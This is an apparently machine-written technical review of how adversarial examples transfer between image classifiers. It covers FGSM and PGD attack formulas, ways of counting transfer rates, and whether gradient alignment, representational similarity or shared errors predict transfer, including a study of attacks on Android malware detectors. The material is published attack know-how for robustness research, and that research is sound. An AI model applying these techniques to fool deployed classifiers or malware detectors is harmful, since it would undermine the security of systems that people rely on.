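# Predicting which models share adversarial examples from gradient alignment, representational similarity and shared errors

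## Adversarial transfer and what it means to predict it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that label a picture from its pixel values. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The network labelled the altered picture a gibbon, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures.

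A year earlier, Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a relatively large share of the images they built to fool one network also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different starting weights, and even networks trained on a separate set of pictures. Researchers call this transfer. The attacker computes the example against a source model (many papers say "surrogate") and then tries it, unchanged, on a target model.

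Transfer rates vary between pairs of models, and they can also differ by direction within a pair. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) compared models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Examples made on BiT-M-R50, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image), fooled ViT-L-16, a transformer that processes the image in patches, 5.7% of the time. Examples made on ViT-L-16 fooled BiT-M-R50 42.5% of the time. Researchers have tried to predict such rates with less compute, using the angle between the models' gradients, the similarity of their internal representations, and their agreement on unattacked images. How well each of these works depends on the attack and on how one counts its successes.

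### Making an adversarial example

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when the model gives little probability to the correct label $y$ of the input $x$. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to raise the loss. The guide for this is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry for every pixel value; each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value goes up. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

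$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Every pixel value moves by the same amount $\epsilon$, up where the gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative. To a first approximation, the change in loss is the sum, over all values, of the gradient entry times the change in that value. If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the sum is at most $\epsilon$ times the total of the entries' absolute values, and the sign step reaches this maximum. Imperceptible changes do so much damage because their effects add up across pixels. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel still moves by only $\epsilon$. On MNIST handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to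 99.9% and that of a deeper "maxout" network to 89.4%.

FGSM is crude. As Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), its purpose is speed, and it does not look for the smallest change that works. The approximation behind it also holds only close to the original image, so one long step can end in a place where the gradient points elsewhere. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

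$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is a projection, which moves any image outside the permitted changes back to the nearest permitted one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) largely established PGD as the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also trained networks on the examples that PGD produced. A network trained this way to hold its prediction under small perturbations is called a robust model.

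The perturbation budget limits the size of the permitted change, measured in some norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change all of them by 4/255, which gives an $\ell_2$ change of about 6.1. Changing a single value by 4/255 would use up an $\ell_2$ budget of 4/255.

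Transfer also depends on whether an attack uses its whole budget. An attack that makes the smallest successful change stops just past the source's decision boundary, which may not be far enough to cross the target's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, therefore used attacks that made the source model err as confidently as the budget allowed.

The attacks described so far are untargeted, which means they succeed with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label $t$ ("targeted" refers to this label, not to the target model). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions of the formula. In the targeted version, the attacker replaces $y$ with $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for $t$.

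### What counts as transfer

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the source that also fool the target. Papers differ in which examples they include in the denominator and what they count as fooling the target. The counts below are invented, for one source, one target and 1,000 test images. We assume the attack always fools the source.

| Way of counting (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
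|---|---|---|
| Target wrong after the attack, all images | 440 of 1,000 | 44% |
| Target wrong after the attack, only images that both models classified correctly before it | 280 of 800 | 35% |
| The same, divided by the success of a direct attack on the target (560 of 800, or 70%) | 35% ÷ 70% | 0.50 |
| Target gives the same wrong label as the source | 112 of 800 | 14% |

The drop from 44% to 35% comes mostly from images that the target misclassified even without a perturbation. Counting those as transfer would make agreement on clean images look like a better predictor than it is, because two models that share many ordinary errors would automatically show "transfer" on those errors. Mahmood and colleagues avoid this by drawing, for each pair, 1,000 images that both models classify correctly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses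 a single set of 500 images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly. The single set is better for comparing pairs because every pair is tested on the same images, though it excludes any image that the weakest model misclassifies.

The normalised transfer rate is the raw transfer rate divided by the success rate of a direct attack on the target. Normalising matters most when some targets are harder to attack than others. Wang and colleagues ran PGD on a robust ResNet-50 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The resulting images fooled a robust ViT-B 8.4% of the time and a robust ConvNeXt-B 1.4% of the time, while direct attacks on those targets succeeded 42.0% and 14.2% of the time. Normalising reduces the sixfold difference in raw rates to a twofold one (0.20 against 0.10), so most of the raw difference came from how hard each target was to attack rather than from its pairing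 with the source.

The most popular metric, according to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), uses a different denominator, dividing the number of examples that fool both models by the number that fool the source. This hardly changes the transfer rate for an ordinary source, because a direct attack on it nearly always succeeds, but it can change the rate a great deal for a robust one. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, PGD fooled the robust ConvNeXt-B on 14.2% of images, and 7.4% of the images made on it fooled the robust ViT-B. The transfer rate among only the images that fooled ConvNeXt-B could be anywhere up to 52%, depending on how many of them also fooled ViT-B.

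Requiring the same wrong label is the strictest of these choices, and the most informative about what the two models have in common. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST in 2014. When their maxout network misclassified an adversarial digit, a softmax classifier gave the same wrong answer 54.6% of the time; among the digits that both got wrong, it did so 84.6% of the time. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, chance would give about 11%. Getting modern image models with a thousand classes to give the same wrong label is harder. Wang and colleagues tested transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three other architectures at a budget of 16/255. OPS, an attack designed for transfer, reached an average of 71.9% untargeted and 11.7% targeted, compared with 6.2% and 0% for plain PGD. At a budget of 4/255, the untargeted rate for OPS fell to 14.3%. A transfer rate, or a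 prediction of one, is therefore close to meaningless unless the attack, budget and goal are stated.

### The three candidate predictors

Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between two models' input gradients at the same image, averaged over many images. Computing it requires gradients from both models and therefore, in practice, access to their parameters.

Representational similarity compares two models' internal activations on the same images. The usual score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1 and is high when both models represent the same pairs of images as similar and the same pairs as different. Computing CKA requires both models' activations but no gradients.

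Agreement on clean inputs is the extent to which two models misclassify the same unperturbed images. Error consistency measures this agreement, correcting for the overlap that the models' accuracies alone would produce. It requires only the models' outputs and the true labels.

A transfer test needs only gradients from the source model and outputs from the target. Gradient alignment and CKA both require more access to the target than that. An attacker who could compute gradient alignment with the target would have no use for it, since the same gradients would allow a direct attack. Of the three measures, only agreement on clean inputs can be computed by an outsider who can only query the target. The other two are useful to people who own the models or want to understand why transfer happens.

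### What a useful forecast must do

A forecast has to work on pairs of models that were not used to fit it. For most purposes, it only needs to rank these pairs correctly from most to least transfer, without getting each percentage right. A new pair may consist of two familiar models whose transfer to and from other models has already been measured, or one of the two may be new. The second case is harder and closer to how people would want to use a forecast.

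It also has to beat a lazy alternative. Some models are strong sources against almost everything and some are weak targets for almost everything, so one can get a long way without looking at the pair at all. Write $\bar{T}_{i}$ for the average transfer rate from source $i$ to all targets, $\bar{T}_{\cdot j}$ for the average rate at which target $j$ falls to all sources, and $\bar{T}$ for the overall average. The baseline forecast is then

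$$\hat{T}_{ij} = \bar{T}_{i} + \bar{T}_{\cdot j} - \bar{T}$$

A similarity measure is useful only if it explains some of the remaining variation in transfer. The gradient cosine, the CKA score and error consistency are also all symmetric, so they stay the same when source and target are swapped. None of them can by itself explain the gap between 5.7% and 42.5% that Mahmood and colleagues found between the two directions of transfer for one pair of models.

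*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) shows why the choice of baseline matters. It trains a decision tree, a predictor made of successive yes-or-no splits, to forecast transfer rates among 20 convolutional networks from CKA scores and the number of layers in each network. The baseline predicts the mean rate for every pair. For untargeted black-box attacks, which do not use the attacked model's gradients, the tree's squared error was 95% lower than the baseline's, but for all untargeted attacks together it was 25% higher. Even the improvement on black-box attacks is hard to attribute to similarity. The average success rate of transferred attacks varied by target network, from 68% for SqueezeNet1_1 to 87% for RegNet_X_32GF, and the test set was a random fifth of the data, so nearly every network in it had also appeared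 in training. A tree could use layer count almost as an identifier for each network and learn that network's average rate. The paper does not include a comparison with the source-and-target baseline on networks kept out of training altogether, which would settle whether similarity explains the improvement.

A full transfer test takes less computation than the number of model pairs suggests, because the examples made on one source can be tested on every target. Twenty models give 380 ordered pairs but require only 20 attacks, after which each target just classifies the images. With ten-step PGD, the setting Wang and colleagues used for classifiers, an attack takes ten gradient computations per image. Gradient alignment takes one per image for each model, which is a modest saving. It saves nothing over FGSM, which needs that same gradient from the source and none from the target. Prediction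 can save more time when attacks are slow. Wang and colleagues' attack on defences that clean up an image before classifying it took 2.3 minutes per image, or about 19 hours for 500 images.

### Who would use one

The most direct use of predicting transfer is choosing a source model. A security tester who wants to know how well a system would withstand outside attackers can generate adversarial examples on hundreds of public models, and would like to start with the few whose examples are most likely to fool the system.

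The developer of a new model has the reverse problem of estimating its exposure to attacks from source models that other people will choose. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that nobody can test all of these sources. They propose that an organisation test a new model before release against more than two, including at least one with a high CKA score relative to it (about 0.55 or more) and at least one with a low score (about 0.35 or less), and then estimate the risk by regression. The plan is sensible if CKA tracks transfer, but for that premise it relies on Klause and Bunzel's study, which had mixed results.

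The remaining reason is scientific. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that examples transfer because networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. Later work has described the idea in terms of non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. If pairs with similar gradients or representations share more adversarial examples than we would expect from the source's average strength and the target's average weakness, that is evidence that the models have learned some of the same features. If similarity doesn't improve on the prediction from those two averages, a high transfer rate may mean only that the target was easy to fool.

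## Why aligned gradients should make attacks transfer

Gradient alignment is the only one of the three measures whose link to transfer follows from how attacks work. Demontis and colleagues derived this link by assuming that the target's loss changes linearly over the whole distance the perturbation covers. This is a strong assumption, and it causes most of the problems with using gradient alignment as a predictor.

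### The derivation

Write $g_s$ for the source's input gradient at the clean image and $g_t$ for the target's. When an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, the target's loss becomes approximately

$$L_t(x + \delta) \approx L_t(x) + \delta^\top g_t$$

The term $\delta^\top g_t$ is the sum of pixel changes times gradient entries that FGSM maximises, here with the target's gradient. An attacker with access to the target would choose the $\delta$ that makes this sum as large as possible. An attacker who has only the source maximises $\delta^\top g_s$ instead. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the best choice is a step of length $\epsilon$ straight along the source's gradient:

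$$\delta = \epsilon \, \frac{g_s}{\|g_s\|_2}$$

Putting this step into the first formula gives the amount by which the target's loss rises:

$$\Delta L_t = \epsilon \, \frac{g_s^\top g_t}{\|g_s\|_2} = \epsilon \, \|g_t\|_2 \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. In a direct attack on the target the angle is zero, so the loss rises by $\epsilon \|g_t\|_2$. Dividing one increase by the other leaves exactly $\cos\varphi$. A source with a cosine of 0.3 raises the target's loss by 30% of what a direct attack would achieve, and a source with a negative cosine makes the target more confident in the right answer.

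An attack can raise the target's loss without making it predict the wrong label. Demontis and colleagues work with two classes, coded $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a classifier that outputs a single score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction. Their loss is $-y f(x)$, so the target makes an error once its loss has risen by more than the margin $m = y f(x)$. A direct attack needs a budget of $m / \|g_t\|_2$ to raise the loss by $m$, and a transferred attack needs $1/\cos\varphi$ times as much. That is twice the budget when the cosine is 0.5 and twenty times the budget when it is 0.05.

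The cosine therefore does not directly predict the normalised transfer rate, even though both compare a transferred attack with a direct one. Suppose that a direct attack needs the same distance on every image and that the source has a cosine of 0.05 throughout, so a transferred attack needs twenty times that distance. The normalised rate is then 0 if the budget is ten times the direct distance and 1 if it is thirty times. Real images differ in their distance from the boundary, so the rate rises gradually with the budget, but its value at any given budget still depends on those distances as well as on the cosine.

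### When the budget limits each pixel

Most experiments on images use an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The attacker's best step on the source is then $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_s)$, the FGSM step, and the target's loss rises by

$$\Delta L_t = \epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{t,i} = \epsilon \sum_i a_i \, |g_{t,i}|$$

where $a_i$ is $+1$ if the two gradients have the same sign at value $i$ and $-1$ if they have opposite signs. A direct attack gets $+1$ everywhere, so the ratio of the two increases is

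$$\frac{\sum_i a_i |g_{t,i}|}{\sum_i |g_{t,i}|}$$

This ratio measures sign agreement, weighted by how much each value affects the target's loss. For example, if an image has four values and the target's gradient entries have sizes 5, 1, 1 and 1, a source that agrees with the target only on the first value's sign gets a ratio of $(5 - 3)/8 = 0.25$. A source that agrees only on the other three gets $-0.25$, so its attack lowers the target's loss even though it matches three of the four signs.

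If a share $p$ of the target's total absolute gradient lies on values where the signs agree, the ratio is $2p - 1$. A ratio of 0.05 therefore requires only 52.5% weighted agreement, barely above the 50% expected from random signs.

Unlike the cosine, the weighted ratio can change when source and target swap places, because the weights come from the target alone. Demontis and colleagues note only that the definition "slightly changes" for norms other than $\ell_2$, but the size of the change depends on the gradients. The expected ratio equals the ordinary cosine if the paired entries follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, but the two can differ a good deal if a few pixels dominate the target's gradient.

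### Gradient size and loss variability

$\Delta L_t$ depends on the length of the target's gradient but not the source's, so swapping source and target can change the loss increase even under an $\ell_2$ budget. Suppose model A has a gradient of length 4, model B has one of length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.2. With a budget of 1, an attack made on A raises B's loss by 0.2, while an attack made on B raises A's loss by 0.8. Differences in gradient length could therefore contribute to the kind of gap between transfer directions that Mahmood and colleagues found, though the formula doesn't show how much of their gap comes from gradient length.

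Demontis and colleagues turn this into a second quantity, the size of the target's input gradient:

$$S(x, y) = \|\nabla_x L_t(x, y)\|_q$$

Here $q$ is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. It is the $\ell_2$ norm for an $\ell_2$ budget and the sum of absolute values for an $\ell_\infty$ budget. With this choice, $S$ is how much a direct attack increases the loss per unit of budget. $S$ depends only on the target, and a target with a large $S$ should be easier to fool with adversarial examples from any source model.

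They warn against comparing $S$ across different learning algorithms. The reason is that, with their loss, multiplying a classifier's score by ten multiplies both $S$ and the margin by ten. The decision boundary stays where it was, and the model is no easier to attack.

Their remaining quantity, $V$, describes the source. It is the variance of the source's loss at a given image when someone retrains the source on fresh samples of the same data:

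$$V(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[L_s(x, y)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_D\left[L_s(x, y)\right]^2$$

where the average runs over training sets $D$. An attacker climbs the source's loss and stops at a peak. If that peak is an accident of one training set, even the same architecture retrained on another sample may not have it, and the attack will fail there. A low $V$ makes such accidents less likely. $V$ does not appear in the formula for $\Delta L_t$, because the derivation takes one particular source as given and looks only at its gradient at the starting image.

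*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) checks the finished adversarial example instead of retraining. It proves an upper bound on how badly an attack can do against a range of target models. The bound includes three things that a single gradient at the clean image does not measure: how well the attack works on the source models, how different the sources and targets are, and how sharply the attack weakens close to the adversarial example. An attack has a better guarantee if it still works throughout the neighbourhood of that example.

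### Almost orthogonal gradients that still transfer

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared the gradients of five convolutional networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They used three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and 100 images that all five classified correctly. The average cosine between two models' gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04, which they described as almost orthogonal. If all networks resembled the same linear classifier, as Goodfellow and colleagues suggested, the cosine would be close to 1. Even with so little alignment, images made by taking a single long step along one model's gradient fooled each of the other models 75% to 93% of the time.

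The puzzle mostly goes away once one asks what a small cosine means in a space with so many dimensions. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with its 150,528 values, two directions picked at random have an average cosine of zero and a typical size of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0026$$

A cosine of 0.05 is about 19 times the typical size expected by chance for a single image, which is about 0.0026. The cosines that Liu and colleagues report are 4 to 16 times that chance value, and they are averages over 100 images, for which the typical size expected by chance is only 0.00026.

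The models' gradients do have something in common, even if it is a small part of each. Chance would not explain the measured averages even if the gradients varied in only 1,000 dimensions instead of spreading evenly over all 150,528. It would then give a typical cosine of 0.03 on a single image, about the same as the measured averages, but only about 0.003 for an average over 100 images, because positive and negative values cancel.

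Many source models can have gradients slightly aligned with the same target's without being aligned with one another. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) proved that up to $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of $\alpha$ with one given direction, as long as the space has that many dimensions. For $\alpha = 0.05$, 400 models could in principle have mutually perpendicular gradients, and an attack built on any one of them could still fool the target with a perturbation twenty times as large as a direct attack needs.

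Liu and colleagues' attacks were large enough for even a small cosine to matter. Their single-step images differed from the originals by a root mean square of about 23.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, this is an $\ell_2$ distance of about 36. If the cosine between the step and the target's gradient is 0.02, a step of that length raises the target's loss as much as a step of 0.7 along the target's own gradient.

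They also made much smaller attacks, with $\ell_2$ lengths of roughly 1.8 to 2.4 on the same conversion. These fooled the source model on every image but fooled other models at most 16% of the time. At a cosine of 0.02, a step of length 2 has only as much effect on another model as a step of length 0.04 along that model's own gradient. The linear formula therefore explains both results reasonably well, although it describes the small attacks only roughly, since they took many steps.

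The large transferred attacks fooled the five models far more often than random noise of the same size because they pointed in a direction that the models shared, if only slightly. Gaussian noise with the same root mean square as these attacks fooled the models on 14% to 33% of images.

The same arithmetic works for the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets, but it requires guessing how far the images lie from the target's boundary. The left-hand column below lists these assumed distances. The calculation also assumes that the loss stays linear and that gradient entries follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, a sign step raises the loss by about 80% as much as an $\ell_2$ step of the same length.

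| Assumed $\ell_2$ distance for a direct attack | $\ell_\infty$ budget for a direct attack | $\ell_\infty$ budget for a source with cosine 0.05 | $\ell_\infty$ budget for a source with cosine 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16/255 | 3.3/255 | 8.2/255 |
| 0.5 | 0.41/255 | 8.2/255 | 21/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.82/255 | 16.5/255 | 41/255 |

Researchers commonly use budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. A direct attack needs only a small fraction of any of these, so the rest can make up for a low cosine. At 16/255, a source with a cosine of 0.05 would succeed on images at the two shorter distances and narrowly fail at the longest. At 4/255, it would succeed only at the shortest. This would help explain why transfer fell so steeply when Wang and colleagues cut their attack budget from 16/255 to 4/255.

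Models trained on handwritten digits, which have only 784 pixels, seem to agree much more closely than ImageNet models do. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues found that they had to move an MNIST digit an average of 1.64 along an adversarial direction to reach the source network's boundary. The other network's boundary was, on average, another 0.32 away in that direction. The attacker therefore had to go about a fifth further to be sure of fooling both, whereas the ImageNet cosines imply going 25 to 100 times as far. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, which they tested on small images, looks much more plausible for digits.

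### Where the linear approximation fails

The linear approximation is much less reliable for a transferred attack than for a direct one, because the next term in the expansion of the loss, the curvature term, grows with the square of the distance. If a cosine of 0.05 forces the attacker to go twenty times as far to get the same linear term, the curvature term is 400 times as large for the same curvature. At that distance, the gradient at the clean image may be a poor predictor of the outcome.

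Liu and colleagues' plots show such departures. When they moved an image along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152 misclassified it over four separate ranges of distance and classified it correctly in between. A linear model would have kept misclassifying the image after the first error. They also moved another image, of an anemone fish, in the direction opposite to the gradient, which should have made the correct label more probable. The models still misclassified it after a shorter distance than when it was moved in a random direction.

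The plots for the anemone fish suggest an explanation of transfer that relies less on gradients. On a plane through the image, the outer boundaries of the five models nearly coincided, but VGG-16 also had a small hole of wrong predictions inside its correct region. A small attack can end in the hole and fool only VGG-16, while a larger one crosses the outer boundary that all five models share. If this pattern is typical, direct and transferred attacks cross different boundaries, and the factor of $1/\cos\varphi$ gives roughly the right budget partly by coincidence. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one plane through one image.

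Curvature can also make the local gradient misleading, which is called gradient masking. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied an Inception v3 network trained on single-step adversarial examples. Its error rate was 26.6% against a direct single-step attack, but 36.3% when attacked with single-step examples made on an ordinary Inception v4. Under the linear approximation, no transferred attack can beat the direct one, because no cosine exceeds 1.

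The defended network's average gradient was larger than that of an ordinary Inception v3 (0.17 against 0.10), so its loss had not simply become flat. Judged by gradient size alone, it would have seemed the more vulnerable of the two. But its loss curved sharply close to each image, and the gradient there pointed away from the directions in which an attack would be effective. The cosine between its single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02. Even in the ordinary Inception v3 it was only 0.13, so the first gradient is a poor guide to the perturbation that a multi-step attack on the same model will find.

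For a multi-step attack such as PGD, the linear approximation applies to each step separately. The total increase in the target's loss is then approximately

$$\Delta L_t \approx \sum_{k} (x^{k+1} - x^{k})^\top \nabla_x L_t(x^{k})$$

Transfer depends on how well the source and target gradients align along the source's whole attack path, but the cosine at the clean image measures only the first step. Alignment tends to be worse at later steps. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* that the two gradients diverge after the first iterations.

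Saturation is a problem for gradient size in particular. Networks usually turn a raw score for each class, called a logit, into a probability, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, the input gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \left(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

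Every term in the gradient is multiplied by the probability of a wrong class, so a model that is confident in the right class has a tiny gradient, however vulnerable it is to attack. Multiplying both logits of a two-class model by ten changes none of its predicted classes, but at an image where the model gave the right class a probability of 90%, it makes the gradient more than ten million times smaller. In theory, this rescaling doesn't change the cosine between the model's gradient and another model's. In practice, the computer may round very small entries to zero, which erases their signs.

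Averaging the cosine over images hides variation that affects how often attacks transfer. Suppose the budget is 15 times the direct-attack distance for every image. If every image has a cosine of 0.05, the attack needs 20 times that distance and never transfers. If half the images have a cosine of 0.1 and the rest have a cosine of zero, the average is still 0.05, but the attack transfers on the images with a cosine of 0.1. The share of images whose cosine exceeds some threshold would be a better summary than the mean, though the right threshold depends on the budget.

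### More than two classes

A two-class model has one score and one gradient that matters. When there are more classes, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of gradients, one for each wrong class, and the weights are the model's probabilities for those classes. Two models can therefore respond to every pixel in the same way and still have different loss gradients, because they assign different probabilities to the wrong classes.

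In an invented case with three classes, two models have logits that are linear in the input and differ only in their constant terms. In both models, moving the input in one direction raises the logit for "wolf" relative to that for "dog", the correct class, and moving it in a perpendicular direction raises the logit for "fox" relative to "dog" at the same rate. Both models give "dog" a probability of 0.9, but the source gives "wolf" 0.09 and "fox" 0.01, while the target gives "wolf" 0.01 and "fox" 0.09.

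A step along the source's gradient changes the target's answer to "wolf" at less than twice the direct-attack distance, whereas the cosine of 0.22 between their loss gradients would imply about 4.6 times that distance. The cosine therefore underestimates transfer here, even though the logits are linear in the input.

Li and colleagues found that such differences in probability matter in real networks. They ran an iterative attack on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks and replaced parts of the source's gradient calculation with the target's. Using the target's probabilities improved transfer a lot, especially in early iterations. Using the target's pattern of active and inactive units in the later layers also helped, and by the end it helped slightly more than using the probabilities. They suggest that the mismatch grows during the attack. After one step the source is usually more wrong than the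 target, so their probabilities differ more, which makes the next pair of gradients differ more too.

Comparing whole Jacobians avoids the dependence on probabilities. A model's Jacobian contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input value, which gives one gradient for each class. It also contains the information a targeted attack needs. An untargeted attack only has to move the image across the nearest class boundary, while a targeted attack has to raise one chosen class above all others. When Liu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on single models, other models gave the chosen label at most 4% of the time. The cosine between two models' gradients of the ordinary loss contains little information about whether a targeted attack will transfer.

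Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, worked out what transfer implies about whole Jacobians. Their main interest was in whether a model trained for one task can be adapted to another, so they had to compare models with different sets of outputs. They therefore allow an affine transformation $g$ of one model's outputs, which multiplies them by a matrix and adds constants, and ask how closely the two Jacobians can then match. For attacks made on a source $f_s$ and tried on a target $f_t$, their gradient-matching theorem has the form

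$$\min_{g} \left\| \nabla f_s^\top - \nabla (g \circ f_t)^\top \right\| = \left\| \nabla f_s^\top \right\| \sqrt{1 - r}$$

where the norms average over inputs and $r$ is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how attacks transfer. If $r$ is 1, the transformed Jacobian of the target reproduces the source's perfectly. The dog, wolf and fox models would match perfectly, because they differ only by constants.

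The number $r$ accounts for other attacks as well as the strongest one. For a small $\ell_2$ budget, the strongest attack on a model is the input direction that its Jacobian stretches the most, called the top singular vector. Liang and colleagues also include the strongest attack perpendicular to that one, then the strongest perpendicular to both, and so on.

For each attack, they record how far it shifts the target's outputs, as a fraction of the shift that the target's own strongest attack causes. They also record whether the output shifts in the two models change direction in the same way from one input to the next. $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are these two quantities for the strongest attack only. If each model has a single output, $\alpha_1$ reduces to the absolute value of the cosine in Demontis and colleagues' derivation.

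Both parts of $r$ matter, because $\alpha_1$ alone can be high when the source's attacks disturb the target strongly but in a way unrelated to their effect on the source, for example by always pushing the target towards the same wrong class. An ordinary untargeted transfer test counts such cases as successes, so a high transfer rate is weaker evidence of matching Jacobians than it may seem. Like the two-class derivation, the theorem holds only for perturbations small enough that the outputs change linearly. It also concerns shifts in the outputs, which may be too small to change the label.

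*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained 16 pairs of LeNets, small convolutional networks, on MNIST. Eight pairs were trained to have parallel Jacobians and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer success was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. This is better evidence that alignment causes transfer than a correlation among existing models would be. But training for a chosen angle may also have changed the size of the gradients or the curvature of the loss, so alignment may not account for the whole gap.

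## How well gradient alignment has predicted transfer

Reported correlations between gradient alignment and transfer are high, above 0.99 in one study. But most come from comparing very similar models, and a much cruder predictor would sometimes do almost as well. A few researchers have also deliberately changed the alignment to see whether transfer would follow. It did, but other properties of the models changed too.

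### Digits and Android malware

Demontis and colleagues tested their derivation on two binary classification problems. The first was to distinguish handwritten eights from nines in MNIST images. In each of ten repetitions, they trained the target on 5,900 digits and the source on a different 5,900. They attacked 1,000 test digits with $\ell_2$ budgets of up to 5, without querying the target.

They used six families of classifier. Three, linear support vector machines (SVMs), logistic regression and ridge classifiers, separate the classes with a flat boundary. The others were SVMs with a curved boundary, neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, and random forests, which combine the votes of 30 decision trees. They trained each family at high and low complexity, mostly by changing the regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They chose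 settings at which the two versions had similar accuracy on clean digits.

Low-complexity sources transferred better on average, most clearly at a budget of 2. Demontis and colleagues counted how often the low-complexity version of each family beat the high-complexity one over ten repetitions. The p-value was below 0.01 for all five families that have gradients, so the low-complexity version must have won all ten times in each family, since nine wins would give 0.02. The repetitions drew on the same pool of digits, so they are not fully independent, but the result was very consistent. Low-complexity sources transferred about as well when trained on a fifth as much data.

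The second problem was detecting Android malware among about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious apps. Each app is a list of features that are present or absent, such as permissions and suspicious web addresses, and Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 most informative features. They attacked 1,000 malicious apps by adding up to 30 features to each, but removed none because that might have stopped the malware from working. Low-complexity sources did better here too, with p-values that imply ten wins out of ten for three families and nine for the other two. Demontis and colleagues state that source and target had separate training data only for the digits, and shared data could have made the malware detectors more alike.

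For each pair of models, they averaged the gradient cosine over unmodified test inputs and compared it with two outcomes. The first was how closely the perturbation made on the source resembled the one made directly on the target. The second was the target's error rate under the transferred attack divided by its error rate under a direct attack. This ratio is close to the normalised transfer rate, but it also counts inputs the target misclassifies without any attack.

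Alignment had a statistically significant correlation with both outcomes on the digits, by Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and by Kendall's, which uses only their ranking. The malware results were consistent with this.

The correlation between gradient alignment and perturbation similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two measures are nearly equal when both models are linear. A linear classifier has the same gradient direction everywhere, and the strongest $\ell_2$ attack on it moves the image straight along that direction, apart from clipping at black and white. Six of the ten models with gradients were linear, so source and target were both linear in 36 of the 100 combinations, and the correlation for those combinations mostly confirms that the attack worked as designed.

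The error ratio is a real test of alignment, because its definition doesn't force it to follow the cosine. But simple, strongly regularised models on two-class problems are where the linear approximation should work best. Some of the correlation may also come from differences between the sources. Demontis and colleagues found that low-complexity sources were better aligned with the targets on average, so alignment could correlate with transfer just by separating good sources from bad ones, without identifying which target suits which source.

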